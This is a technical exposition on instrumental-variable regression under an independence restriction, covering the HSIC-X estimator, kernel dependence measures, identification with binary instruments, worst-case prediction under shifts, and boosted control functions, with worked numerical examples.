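Least squares gives the wrong slope because H affects Y and is correlated with X. X has variance 2 and covariance 1 with H, so Cov(X, Y) = −2·2 − 4·1 = −8, and the slope is −8/2 = −4.

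The residual of a predictor with slope b is

R = −(2 + b)Z·ε_X − (6 + b)H + ε_Y

Each term has mean zero given Z, so the mean residual is zero at every value of Z, whatever the slope. No choice of η can therefore distinguish a slope of −2 from −4 or any other value. The first-stage slope of two-stage least squares is also zero, so its estimate in any sample is a ratio of two sampling errors. Anchor regression returns −4 for every γ.

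The variance of the residual does depend on the slope:

Var(R | Z) = (2 + b)²Z² + (6 + b)² + 1

This is free of Z only at b = −2.

| Slope b | Variance at Z = 0 | Variance at Z = ±1 | Variance at Z = ±2 | Training risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 11 | 38 | 11 |
| −4 (least squares) | 5 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| −3 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| −2 (causal) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| −1 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 27 |

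At the causal slope, the residual is −4H + ε_Y, which doesn't involve Z, so its whole distribution is the same for every value of Z.

The values of Z also matter. If Z were +1 or −1 with equal probability, it would only flip the sign of ε_X, which has a symmetric distribution. Nothing observable would depend on Z, so every slope would pass, whereas only a slope of −2 passes when Z is 0 or 1.

### How a binary instrument can identify a curve

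Many instruments used in practice are binary, including the college-proximity indicator in the schooling data. With a binary instrument, the moment restriction gives two equations, one for each group. These are enough to determine an intercept and a slope, but not a curve with more coefficients.

A small example shows how independence adds the missing information. Let Z be 0 or 1, let the other variables be standard normal, and let

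X = Z + H + ε_X

Y = f⁰(X) + H + ε_Y

where f⁰ is an unknown quadratic. Consider the rival function f⁰(x) + τ(x² − x). The average of X² − X is 2 − 0 = 2 in the group with Z = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2 in the group with Z = 1. The rival's mean residual is therefore the same in both groups for every τ, and an intercept removes it. But the residual variance is

2 + 2τ + 10τ² when Z = 0

2 − 2τ + 10τ² when Z = 1

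and the two are equal only when τ = 0. Any other quadratic rival already fails the comparison of means, so independence identifies f⁰ up to a constant.

The variances differ because x² − x slopes down around x = 0, where the first group is centred, and up around x = 1, where the second is. The rival's error therefore adds to the confounding in one group and partly cancels it in the other.

Loh gives a general result for a binary instrument and a predictor with K possible values, where the unknown function is a list of K numbers. Independence requires the average of R^m to be the same in both groups for every power m for which it exists, and each power gives one polynomial equation in the K numbers. If the instrument changes the probability of every proper subset of the predictor's values, the first K powers leave at most K! candidate functions (six if K = 3), and the next power usually leaves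 only one.

"Usually" is as far as the result goes. Loh also proves that if K is at least 3 and every value of X occurs in both groups, some distributions of Y allow two different functions to have residuals independent of Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a simple linear case in which this happens:

X = 2Z·H + ε_X

Y = X − H + ε_Y

with Z equal to 0 or 1. The variance of X is 1 in one group and 5 in the other, so the instrument has a strong effect. Substituting for X gives Y = (2Z − 1)H + ε_X + ε_Y. Z only changes the sign of H here, so Y itself is independent of Z. A slope of 0 therefore passes, as does the causal slope of 1.

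Independence can also identify the causal slope when X is independent of Z, which would normally make the instrument useless. In another of their models, X = (2Z − 1)H + ε_X and Y = X + H + ε_Y, so Z reverses the direction of the confounding without changing the distribution of X. With slope b, the residual variances in the two groups differ by 4(1 − b), so the residual is independent of Z only at the causal slope of 1. An analyst can't tell from X and Z alone whether independence will identify the causal function.

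*Nonparametric Instrumental Regressions with (Potentially Discrete) Instruments Independent of the Error Term* (Centorrino, Fève and Florens, 2019) studies a continuous predictor with a binary instrument. It gives a condition under which the true function is locally the only solution. Roughly, the dependence between the predictor and the error must differ between the two groups defined by the instrument. The paper also gives a condition that rules out distant solutions, but describes it as extremely difficult to verify in practice.

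Their simplest estimator chooses f so that the distribution functions of the residuals in the two groups are as close as possible. Their more flexible version, which does not fix the form of f, recovered the general shape of a quadratic and a sine curve in simulations with 1,000 observations. They then applied it to 1,655 British households to estimate how food's share of spending changes with total spending, using gross income as the instrument. The estimates were similar whether they treated income as continuous or divided it into 2, 5 or 15 groups.

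### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Comparing variances is enough for the examples above, but in general the dependence could appear in any feature of the distribution. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, covers all of them with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two values are. A common choice for the residual is the Gaussian kernel

k(r, r′) = exp(−(r − r′)² / (2σ²))

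The kernel equals 1 when r = r′ and falls towards 0 as the two values move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. A second kernel l does the same for Z. If Z is discrete, l can be 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise.

Let (R, Z), (R′, Z′) and (R″, Z″) be three independent draws from the same distribution. Then

HSIC(R, Z) = E[k(R, R′)·l(Z, Z′)] + E[k(R, R′)]·E[l(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(R, R′)·l(Z, Z″)]

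If R and Z are independent, the three terms of HSIC are 1, 1 and −2 times E[k(R, R′)]·E[l(Z, Z′)], so HSIC is zero. The converse, that R and Z are independent if HSIC is zero, depends on the kernels. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves it by showing that HSIC is a squared distance between the joint distribution of R and Z and the distribution they would have if they were independent. With characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

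With the kernels k(r, r′) = r·r′ and l(z, z′) = z·z′, which are not characteristic, HSIC reduces to Cov(R, Z)² and so detects only correlation. The Gaussian kernel in effect replaces R with infinitely many functions of R, and HSIC sums their squared covariances with functions of Z. *Least-Squares Independence Regression for Non-Linear Causal Inference under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2011) expresses HSIC as the sum of squared singular values of a cross-covariance operator.

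To estimate HSIC from n observations, the analyst fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities k(r_i, r_j) and a matrix L with the similarities l(z_i, z_j). The estimate is, up to a scaling factor such as 1/n²,

tr(KHLH)

Here tr is the trace and H is the centring matrix, not the hidden confounder. H has entries 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts the row and column means.

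Four observations are enough to do this by hand. Suppose the residuals are −1 and 1 for the two records with Z = 0, and −3 and 3 for the two with Z = 1. The mean is zero in both groups, so the correlation is zero, but the spread differs. With σ = 2, the matrix K is

| | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **1** | 0.607 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.607 |
| **−3** | 0.607 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.011 |
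| **3** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 1 |

With the discrete kernel for Z and groups of equal size, the centred L is +1/2 for pairs in the same group and −1/2 for the rest. The same-group entries of K add up to 5.24 and the other entries to 2.97, so the trace is half the difference, or 1.13. Dividing by n² = 16 gives an estimate of 0.07. If the residuals were −1 and 1 in both groups, both sums would be 6.43 and the estimate would be exactly zero.

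The estimate from a real sample is almost never exactly zero, even when the variables are independent. To judge whether it is too large to be due to chance, the analyst can shuffle the Z values many times and recompute the estimate each time, or use a gamma distribution to approximate the estimate's distribution under independence.

### The HSIC-X algorithm

HSIC-X (the X stands for "exogenous") fits a function f by minimizing the estimated HSIC between its residuals and Z. Researchers had already used HSIC as a regression objective in 2009, but to make the residuals independent of the predictors (*Least-Squares Independence Regression for Non-Linear Causal Inference under Non-Gaussian Noise*). That goal doesn't suit hidden confounding, where even the causal function has residuals that depend on the predictors.

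The procedure works with any model that can be trained by gradient descent, such as a set of basis functions or a neural network:

1. Choose a Gaussian kernel for the residuals, and a Gaussian or discrete kernel for Z depending on its type.
2. Set each Gaussian bandwidth by the median heuristic, which takes σ to be the median distance between pairs of observations.
3. Start from the least-squares fit.
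4. Draw a random batch of observations, compute tr(KHLH), and move the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces it. Repeat until convergence, recomputing the residual bandwidth at regular intervals.
5. Test whether the final residuals are independent of Z. If the test rejects independence, restart from random coefficients, up to a set number of times.
6. Add the average residual to the fitted function as an intercept.

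The bandwidth needs updating because the residuals change scale during fitting. With a fixed bandwidth, HSIC also falls towards zero when the residuals become very large, because the kernel then treats nearly all pairs as equally dissimilar. An optimiser could therefore lower the penalty by making the predictions worse.

The algorithm uses restarts because the objective isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. Saengkyongam and colleagues also suggest starting from the two-stage least squares fit. The test in step 5 will tend to reject too rarely because it uses the same data on which the algorithm has just minimised HSIC.

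The last step is necessary because adding a constant to every residual leaves HSIC unchanged, so the intercept has to come from the assumption that the error in Y has mean zero. The paper's formula subtracts the average residual, which would double the average error instead of removing it, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the method.

### What the consistency theorem covers

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that HSIC-X converges to the causal function as the sample grows. More precisely, the largest difference between the estimate and f⁰ over all x tends to zero in probability. The theorem assumes that

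- the instrument model holds, and the independence restriction identifies θ⁰
- f⁰ is a linear combination of known, bounded basis functions, with coefficients in a closed and bounded set
- the kernels are characteristic, bounded and smooth, and stay fixed

The proof first shows that the estimated HSIC is close to its population value for all permitted coefficients at once. The population value is zero only at θ⁰, so the coefficients that minimise the estimate must be near θ⁰. The same argument works for other dependence measures that are zero only under independence, have consistent estimates and vary smoothly enough with θ.

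The algorithm departs from these assumptions in several ways. It recomputes the bandwidth from the data; the authors acknowledge this and say that sample splitting could address it. The theorem also concerns the global minimum, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. Even the linear simulations with normal variables fall outside the theorem as stated, because the basis function φ(x) = x is unbounded. Neural networks fall outside it too, because they are not linear combinations of known basis functions. The theorem gives no convergence rate or standard errors.

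To build a confidence set, the analyst instead tests independence at each candidate θ and keeps the values that the test does not reject. If the test has the right error rate, the set contains θ⁰ with the chosen probability.

### Adding the predictive loss

When Z has a weak effect on X, many functions have residuals that look nearly independent of Z, and the choice between them is unstable. HSIC-X-pen therefore adds the predictive loss to the objective:

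HSIC(R, Z) + λ · Σ ℓ(y_i − f(x_i))

The first term is the sample estimate, ℓ is a convex loss such as the squared error, and λ ≥ 0. As λ grows, the solution approaches the ordinary predictive fit. In the variance-only model above, with squared-error loss, that fit has a slope of −4 and a training risk of 9. As λ approaches zero, the slope approaches −2 and the training risk rises to 17.

The published algorithm uses weights λ and 1 − λ instead of 1 and λ. For λ below 1, this gives the same family of solutions, but each solution has a different λ. The value also depends on whether the software divides the two terms by the sample size, so you can't reuse a λ from one implementation in another.

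The predictive loss also matters when several functions are invariant. In the model where slopes of 0 and 1 both leave a residual independent of Z, the slope of 0 has a risk of 3 and the slope of 1 has a risk of 2, so a small λ selects the slope of 1. This is also the causal slope, but the loss selects it only because it predicts better. For prediction under shifts in Z, the most accurate invariant predictor can be the right target even when it isn't causal, as the next section explains.

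### How well the method recovers causal functions in simulations

The main experiments use the model

X = Z·ε_X + αZ + H

Y = f⁰(X) − 4H + ε_Y

The constant α controls how strongly Z shifts the mean of X, and α = 0 gives the variance-only model. Saengkyongam and colleagues vary α, the instrument (normal or binary), and f⁰ (linear or a wavy nonlinear function with 12 coefficients). Each setting has 1,000 observations and 10 repetitions. The error is the average squared distance between the estimated and true functions.

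With the correct basis functions, HSIC-X is more accurate than two-stage least squares in almost every setting. At α = 0, two-stage least squares does worse than even ordinary least squares, as expected, because the instrument has no effect on the mean. It also does worse than ordinary least squares at every α when the instrument is binary and the function is nonlinear, because the means of two groups cannot determine 12 coefficients. HSIC-X clearly improves on ordinary least squares in both situations.

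HSIC-X also does better in some settings where the moment restriction is sufficient, especially when α is small. In those settings, a wrong function changes both the mean and the spread of the residuals across values of Z, and HSIC-X can use both.

Saengkyongam and colleagues also start the algorithm at the true coefficients to check whether local minima are a problem. The accuracy is about the same as when they start from the least-squares estimate, except for a slight difference in the nonlinear binary case.

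In a second set of experiments, a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units replaces the known basis functions. HSIC-X has lower error than DeepIV and DeepGMM, two neural-network estimators that rely on moment restrictions. As α increases, its accuracy approaches that of a regression on unconfounded data. HSIC-X-pen performs about the same as HSIC-X, so these experiments give little evidence that the predictive loss helps estimate causal functions.

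In linear models with three or five predictors, HSIC-X clearly beats two-stage least squares when there are fewer instruments than predictors. Otherwise, the two perform about equally well.

All these simulations suit HSIC-X, because the instrument always affects the spread of X and the error in Y is always additive and fully independent of Z. The simulations show that the algorithm can use higher-order information when it exists, but not how often real instruments provide it. They also use only ten repetitions per setting.

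### Schooling and earnings

Saengkyongam and colleagues also apply HSIC-X to the schooling data described earlier. They assume that education has a linear effect on the logarithm of the wage, so the instrument's two values are enough to identify the effect under the moment restriction as well. The only possible benefit of independence here is a more precise estimate.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
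|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The HSIC-X estimate corresponds to a wage about 17% higher per year of education. Its interval is half as wide as the two-stage least squares interval and, unlike that one, excludes the least-squares estimate. The data therefore give evidence of hidden confounding under the independence restriction, but not under the moment restriction alone.

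College proximity is not randomly assigned, so the analysis has to adjust for experience, race and geography, together called W. In general, this adjustment requires the residual to be independent of Z given W, which is harder to measure than ordinary independence. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe two ways to avoid measuring conditional independence. The first subtracts from Z the part that W predicts and makes the residual independent of what remains of Z. This assumes that Z is a function of W plus independent noise, which a binary Z cannot satisfy exactly if its distribution depends on W. The second includes an additive effect of W in the predictor and makes the residual independent of Z and W together. This requires W to be independent of the hidden confounders, a strong assumption when W includes race and region.

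The narrower interval is only as reliable as these assumptions. For example, wages might vary more among men from areas with colleges, perhaps because those areas are more urban. Two-stage least squares could still be valid then, but the HSIC-X interval could be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### When errors are uncorrelated with Z but not independent of it

Errors whose variance depends on Z are called heteroscedastic, and they can mislead an independence penalty badly. Take the variance-only model with Z equal to 0 or 1, and suppose that ε_Y has variance 2 when Z = 0 and variance 1 when Z = 1. The residual variances for slope b are now

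(6 + b)² + 2 when Z = 0

(2 + b)² + (6 + b)² + 1 when Z = 1

The residual variances in the two groups are equal when (2 + b)² = 1, which happens at slopes of −1 and −3. Because the residuals are normal in each group, both of these wrong slopes leave a residual that is exactly independent of Z, and an HSIC test would give no sign of a problem. The causal slope of −2 gives variances of 18 and 17, so the test would reject it given a large enough sample.

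The causal slope still satisfies the moment restriction here, but so does every other slope. If Z also shifted the mean of X, two-stage least squares would recover −2 in large samples despite the unequal variances. No slope would be invariant, so HSIC-X would return the one with the least measured dependence, which might not be −2.

Heteroscedastic errors can arise even when the instrument Z is as good as randomly assigned. Suppose education X raises some men's wages more than others'. If man i has slope β_i and the predictor uses the average slope β, the residual includes (β_i − β)X. The spread of this term grows with the size of X, so the spread changes whenever Z changes X. Saengkyongam and colleagues rule this out by assuming the effect of X is the same for everyone.

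The additive form of the error is just as important. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2025) simulates data in which Z is independent of all the noise, but H and ε_Y enter Y inside a nonlinear function, so the residual Y − f(X) is not independent of Z. The HSIC test rejected independence throughout training at every instrument strength tested, and HSIC-X estimated the mean effect poorly when the instrument did not shift the mean of X. In a second design, with additive noise, HSIC-X remained accurate even when the instrument was weak.

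Their own method still assumes that Z is independent of the noise, but not that the noise is additive. A neural network generates X and Y from Z and from noise drawn independently of it, and training matches the simulated distribution of X and Y given Z to the observed one. Because the model builds in independence, it needs no penalty. However, the main identification result requires each predictor to be strictly increasing or decreasing in its own noise term, and the instrument to vary enough that every value of X is compatible with every value of that noise. A later section compares the method's accuracy with that of HSIC-X.

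Tsyawo and Soale (2021), in *A Distance Covariance-based Estimator*, weaken the assumption in a different way. They use distance covariance, which also detects dependence that correlation misses, and allow instruments that are uncorrelated with the predictors. Their conditions mainly concern the median of the difference between two observations' errors, which they argue is no stronger than what conventional instrumental-variable methods assume about the errors.

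An analyst can also test the independence restriction directly. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) fits a function h(X) on one sample and computes HSIC between Y − h(X) and Z on another. The test is valid only if the error in estimating h is negligible, which requires a fitting sample much larger than the test sample. A rejection can mean an invalid instrument, unequal error variances or a non-additive error, and the test alone cannot distinguish between them.

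## When does an independent residual give the best worst-case prediction?

An analyst who only wants good predictions can use any function whose error stays small when Z shifts, even if it isn't the causal function. Several functions may qualify. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove two theorems about invariant predictors, which are those whose residual is independent of Z. The first is that an invariant predictor's risk does not change when the distribution of Z does. The second gives conditions under which the most accurate invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case risk of all predictors, invariant or not.

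### Constant risk under shifts in Z

The setting is the instrument model used above, with X = g(Z, H, ε_X) and Y = f⁰(X) + h(H, ε_Y). An intervention i replaces the distribution of Z and leaves everything else in the model alone. Let E_i be the expectation under that intervention and E the expectation in training. If the residual R = Y − f(X) is independent of Z in training, then for any loss ℓ

E_i[ℓ(R)] = E_i[ E_i[ℓ(R) | Z] ]

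= E_i[ E[ℓ(R) | Z] ]

= E_i[ E[ℓ(R)] ]

= E[ℓ(R)]

The first line averages over the values of Z. The second line holds because Z has no causes in the model, so changing how often a value of Z occurs does not change what happens when it occurs. The third line uses independence, which leaves a constant.

The second step works only at values of Z for which the training distribution determines the conditional risk. The theorem therefore requires that every event with probability zero in training still has probability zero after the intervention. This allows the intervention to make rare values of Z common, but not to introduce new values. If Z is a hospital label, the guarantee covers any mixture of the training hospitals but does not extend to a hospital absent from training.

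If the residual is independent of the instrument Z, its whole distribution, including the tails, stays the same when the distribution of Z shifts, so its mean squared error is constant. Zero correlation with Z does not ensure even a constant mean squared error. In the earlier model where the instrument changes only the variance of X, the least-squares predictor has a residual uncorrelated with Z, but its mean squared error rises from 9 to 21 if the standard deviation of Z doubles.

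### A case where the causal function is not the most accurate

A constant risk can still be a high one, and invariant predictors can differ in how high. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention a model in which independence does not identify the causal function. In linear form it is

X₁ = H

X₂ = Z + H

Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + H + ε

where Z, H and ε are independent with mean zero and variance one. A predictor with coefficients c₁ and c₂ has the residual

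R = (b₂ − c₂)Z + (b₁ − c₁ + b₂ − c₂ + 1)H + ε

Independence from Z forces c₂ = b₂. The residual is then (b₁ + 1 − c₁)H + ε, which doesn't involve Z for any value of c₁. Independence therefore leaves the coefficient of X₁ free, and the training risk decides between the candidates:

(b₁ + 1 − c₁)² + 1

The minimum risk is 1, at c₁ = b₁ + 1. The causal function has c₁ = b₁ and a risk of 2. The first predictor does better because X₁ carries information about the confounder H, and a shift in Z does not affect that information.

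The advantage disappears if something other than Z shifts. Suppose an outside force moves X₁ by s in the test data, so that X₁ = H + s. The more accurate predictor now has the residual ε − s and a risk of 1 + s². The causal function still has the residual H + ε and a risk of 2, so it is better when |s| > 1. At s = 3, the risks are 10 and 2. We cannot detect this problem from the training data because X₁ never moved independently of H there.

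This example is special in one way. Ordinary least squares also gives b₁ + 1 and b₂, because X₁ equals H exactly and X₂ adds nothing. To see the penalty do some work, let X₁ measure H with noise, so that X₁ = H + ε₁ with ε₁ of variance one. Write the coefficients as b₁ + d₁ and b₂ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the corrections to the causal function. The risk is

(1 − d₁ − d₂)² + d₁² + d₂²·E[Z²] + 1

Least squares now sets d₁ = d₂ = 1/3, because both variables carry information about H. An invariant predictor must have d₂ = 0, and the most accurate such predictor has d₁ = 1/2.

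| Predictor | d₁ | d₂ | E[Z²] = 1 (training) | E[Z²] = 2.5 | E[Z²] = 7 | E[Z²] = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Most accurate invariant | 1/2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Causal | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If only Z shifts, there is no reason to prefer the causal function here, because its risk is half a unit higher than that of the most accurate invariant predictor, however large the shift.

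### Why the most accurate invariant predictor can be optimal

The table leaves open whether some fourth predictor, not itself invariant, might have a smaller worst-case risk. The second theorem rules this out under certain conditions. Let S be the set of predictors that Z affects, directly or through other variables, and let X_S and X_rest be the predictors inside and outside this set. In the example, X_S is X₂ and X_rest is X₁. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that

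- the interventions on Z introduce no new values, as in the first theorem
- the loss is convex, and the candidate predictors include every function of X with finite mean square
- some allowed intervention i* makes X_S independent of H given X_rest
- X has the same support under i* as in training

They also require the training distribution to have a suitable density. Under these conditions, the smallest training risk among invariant predictors equals the smallest worst-case risk among all predictors.

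The third and most important condition is that, under i*, the predictors that Z affects provide no further information about the confounder once we know the other predictors. Saengkyongam and colleagues call such an intervention partially confounding-removing. It removes the confounding of X_S but not that of X_rest.

To prove the theorem, take any predictor f. Its worst-case risk is at least its risk under i*, because i* is one of the allowed interventions. Now write f as the causal function plus a correction δ(X_S, X_rest), so that the residual is

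h(H, ε_Y) − δ(X_S, X_rest)

Under i*, once X_rest is known, the way δ varies with X_S is unrelated to the error h(H, ε_Y) that it is supposed to predict. It only adds noise. Replacing δ by its average over X_S, given X_rest, therefore can't increase the risk when the loss is convex (this is Jensen's inequality). The result is a predictor of the form

f⁰(X) + φ(X_rest)

whose residual is h(H, ε_Y) − φ(X_rest). Z affects nothing in this expression, so the new predictor is invariant. By the first theorem, its risk under i* is also its risk in training and under every other allowed intervention. So for every f there is an invariant predictor whose constant risk is no higher than the worst-case risk of f, and the most accurate invariant predictor must be at least as good as that one.

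The support condition is needed because i* defines φ only at values of X that occur under i*. If some training values of X never occur under i*, the formula for the residual might fail at those values.

For squared loss, the optimal correction is the average error in Y given the predictors that Z doesn't affect:

φ(X_rest) = E[h(H, ε_Y) | X_rest]

In the noisy example this is E[H | X₁] = X₁/2, as in the table.

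The condition on i* is hard to meet when Z simply adds to X. In the noisy example, X₂ = Z + H remains informative about H however widely Z varies, although it becomes less informative as the variation grows. If the test distributions satisfy E[Z²] ≤ 2, the best corrections are d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.2, which is the anchor regression solution with γ = 2. Their worst-case risk is 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the most accurate invariant predictor. The gap closes as the bound on E[Z²] rises, so full invariance is the right target for very strong shifts but a little too conservative for moderate ones. The original example, in which X₁ = H, meets the condition on i* without any intervention because X₁ already determines H. If H is continuous, this example lacks the required density, but the conclusion still holds because the predictor with c₁ = b₁ + 1 is the conditional mean of Y whatever the distribution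 of Z.

### When the causal function is the best choice

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) work out when the causal function minimises the worst-case risk. They consider interventions on X and on exogenous variables, and call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes all of X independent of H. Assigning X at random is one such intervention.

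A single confounding-removing intervention in the allowed set is enough to make the causal function optimal. Let ξ = h(H, ε_Y) be the error in Y. The causal function has the risk Var(ξ) under every intervention on X or on the exogenous variables. Under a confounding-removing intervention, X is independent of ξ, so any other predictor f has the risk

E_i[(f⁰(X) − f(X))²] + Var(ξ)

which is at least Var(ξ). No predictor can therefore have a worst-case risk below that of the causal function.

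Even if no intervention removes the confounding, Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal function is the unique optimum among linear predictors if the interventions can make X vary without limit in every direction. This means that the smallest eigenvalue of E_i[XXᵀ] must be unbounded over the set of interventions. Shifts in Z do not meet this condition in the examples above because they move X₂ but never X₁, which is why an invariant predictor other than the causal function could have a lower worst-case error.

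The distance between the best predictor and the causal function f⁰ is also bounded. If f has a worst-case risk no larger than that of f⁰, the mean squared distance between the two functions is at most 4·Var(ξ) under every allowed intervention. When confounding is weak and Y has little noise, other predictors can't improve much on the causal function.

The possible loss depends on whether the analyst has specified the right interventions. Suppose the analyst finds the optimal predictor for one set of interventions on X, but the test data come from another. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the first set contains the second, this predictor is at least as good in the worst case as the causal function. Otherwise it may be worse, even in linear models. The shift of X₁ in the example has the same effect. An analyst who is fairly sure that future changes will act through Z should use the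 most accurate invariant predictor, but one who suspects that X₁ could also change for other reasons has reason to give up some accuracy and use the causal function, if it can be identified.

### Shifts beyond the training support

Both theorems of Saengkyongam and colleagues exclude new values of Z, and this restriction is more than a technicality. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, construct a model in which an independent residual gives no protection at a new value. A simple version is

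X = Z + V

Y = V + U

where U and V are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and Z is −1 or 1 in training. X has no effect on Y, so the causal function is zero, with a risk of 2/3.

In training, X is positive when Z = 1 and negative when Z = −1. The sign of X therefore reveals Z, and the predictor

f(x) = x − 1 for x > 0, and x + 1 for x ≤ 0

recovers V exactly. Its residual is U, which is independent of Z, and its risk is only 1/3. But suppose Z is 0 in the test data. X then lies between −1 and 1, well inside its training range. The predictor still assumes that Z is −1 or 1, so its residual is U + 1 or U − 1 and its risk is 4/3, twice that of the causal function. If Z is 3, and the predictor stays constant beyond the training range of X, the risk is 5/3.

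A few training observations at Z = 0 would reveal the problem, but only if the penalty detects more than differences in means. Gnecco and colleagues let Z be 0 in a sixth of the training data. This predictor's mean residual is zero at all three values of Z, and its training risk is 1/2, still below the causal function's 2/3. A method that compares only means would therefore choose this predictor over the causal function. The predictor fails a test of full independence, however, because its residuals at Z = 0 have a different distribution from those at ±1.

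Christiansen and colleagues set out which assumptions allow an analyst to learn the worst-case optimal predictor from training data. These assumptions depend on where the shift acts and whether it moves X outside its training support.

| The shift acts on | X stays within its training support | X leaves its training support |
|---|---|---|
| X directly | The data identify f⁰ on the support | Also, the values of f⁰ on the support determine it everywhere |
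| The exogenous variable A | The data identify f⁰ on the support and the effect of A on X | Also, the values of f⁰ on the support determine it everywhere |

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, anchor regression works without identifying f⁰ because in a linear model the analyst knows how both f⁰ and the effect of A continue beyond the data.

For shifts that act on X directly, either at least one intervention must also remove the confounding, or all of them must leave the way H enters X unchanged. Christiansen and colleagues use a linear model to show what can go wrong otherwise. In their model, H has standard deviation σ but enters both X and Y only as H/σ, so the training data contain no information about σ. An intervention that sets X = iH, for some positive number i, makes the best slope β + 1/(iσ), where β is the causal slope. Nobody can compute this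 slope from the training data, and every fixed slope other than β has an arbitrarily large risk for some value of σ.

If f⁰ can be any continuous function, no predictor is guaranteed to extrapolate well, even if the data identify f⁰ perfectly on the support. For every predictor, some model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's excess worst-case risk arbitrarily large, because the true function can turn sharply upwards just past the last observation.

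Assuming that f⁰ is linear does not always help. If A takes new values and its effect on X could be any continuous function, A might move X by any amount. With hidden confounding, every predictor except the causal function can then be arbitrarily bad. The same difficulty arises with a category of A absent from training, such as a new hospital, which can move X outside its training support. Methods for generalising to new environments therefore need an assumption about how those environments resemble the old ones.

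A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the slope of f⁰ never exceeds K in size, the test values of X lie within a distance δ of the training support, and some intervention removes the confounding. An analyst who knows f⁰ on the support can then extend it, within the same limit on the slope, with an excess worst-case risk of at most

4δ²K² + 4δK·√Var(ξ)

With K = 1 and Var(ξ) = 1, the bound is 0.44 at δ = 0.1 and 8 at δ = 1. If the interventions instead preserve the confounding, the corresponding bound for the optimal predictor is 12δ²K² + 32δK·√Var(ξ), or 3.32 at δ = 0.1. That is more than three times the noise variance, which is too loose to be very useful. But the bounds show that the danger grows gradually with distance from the data when the function is known to be smooth.

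Christiansen and colleagues also propose NILE, an estimator that uses an instrument to estimate the causal function under a particular extrapolation assumption. It fits a smooth curve within an interval and extends it in a straight line on both sides.

### Boosted control functions

Gnecco and colleagues offer a way to reach the most accurate invariant predictor without a dependence penalty. They assume that Z shifts the mean of X linearly:

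X = M₀Z + V

Y = f⁰(X) + U

Z is independent of the errors U and V, but U and V may depend on each other, which allows for hidden confounding. The matrix M₀ determines the directions in which Z can move X.

1. Regress X on Z to estimate M₀, and compute V = X − M₀Z.
2. Find the combinations of predictors that Z does not move. Call them RᵀX.
3. Regress Y on X and V together, in the additive form f(X) + γ(V). The function γ captures the part of the error in Y that V predicts.
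4. Regress γ(V) on RᵀX, and add the result to f(X).

Econometricians call γ the control function and have long used the first and third steps to estimate f⁰. The last step is new. V is not available at test time, because computing it requires Z. But the part of γ(V) that RᵀX predicts is available, and a shift in Z does not disturb it. The final predictor is the boosted control function

f⁰(X) + E[γ(V) | RᵀX]

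In the noisy example, Z moves only X₂, so RᵀX is X₁. The control function is γ(V) = H, and its regression on X₁ is X₁/2. The method therefore gives the invariant predictor in the table, with a training risk 1/6 higher than that of least squares. If Z moves X in every direction, there is no RᵀX, and the boosted control function is f⁰.

The third step may not separate f from γ uniquely. In one example from Gnecco and colleagues, X₁ = Z + V₁, X₂ = Z + V₂, f⁰(X) = X₁ and γ(V) = V₁. Because X₁ − X₂ = V₁ − V₂, the sum X₁ + V₁ equals (2X₁ − X₂) + V₂, and we cannot tell from the data which split is right. Both splits still lead to the same final predictor. For example, if V₁ and V₂ are independent with equal variances, the first split gives X₁ + (X₁ − X₂)/2 and the second gives (2X₁ − X₂) − (X₁ − X₂)/2, which are equal. Gnecco and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which every valid split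 leads to the same final predictor. The first requires a continuous Z and smooth f⁰ and γ. The second requires a categorical Z, a linear γ, and enough overlap between the categories in the values of X.

Their optimality theorem also relaxes the condition on i*. It is enough for the confounding of the predictors that Z moves to disappear in the limit of increasingly strong shifts, as it does in the noisy example when E[Z²] grows, so no single intervention has to remove it. If Z can be normal with arbitrarily large variance, this condition holds if U and V are jointly normal, or if γ is bounded and V has a density. The theorem still requires either that f⁰ extrapolate in a known way or that the test data stay within the training distribution.

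The first step is a linear regression and the second is matrix algebra. The last two steps can use any regression method, including random forests and boosted trees, so the analyst avoids the non-convex optimisation of HSIC. But the model for X is much more restrictive. If Z is the hospital, for example, the distribution of X in each hospital must be a shifted copy of the others. If Z changes only the spread of X, the first step finds no effect, the second treats every predictor as unaffected by Z, and the method returns the ordinary regression of Y on X. When Z shifts X only slightly in some direction, the second step needs a lot of data to find the directions in which Z does not shift X.

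Gnecco and colleagues test the method on simulated data with ten predictors, five exogenous variables and 1,000 training observations. They multiply the standard deviation of Z in the test data by factors up to 10 and average over 50 repetitions. The risk of the estimated boosted control function stays roughly constant, close to the theoretical optimum and below that of the true f⁰. When Z moves X in many directions, the least-squares forest has lower risk if nothing shifts but much higher risk under large shifts.

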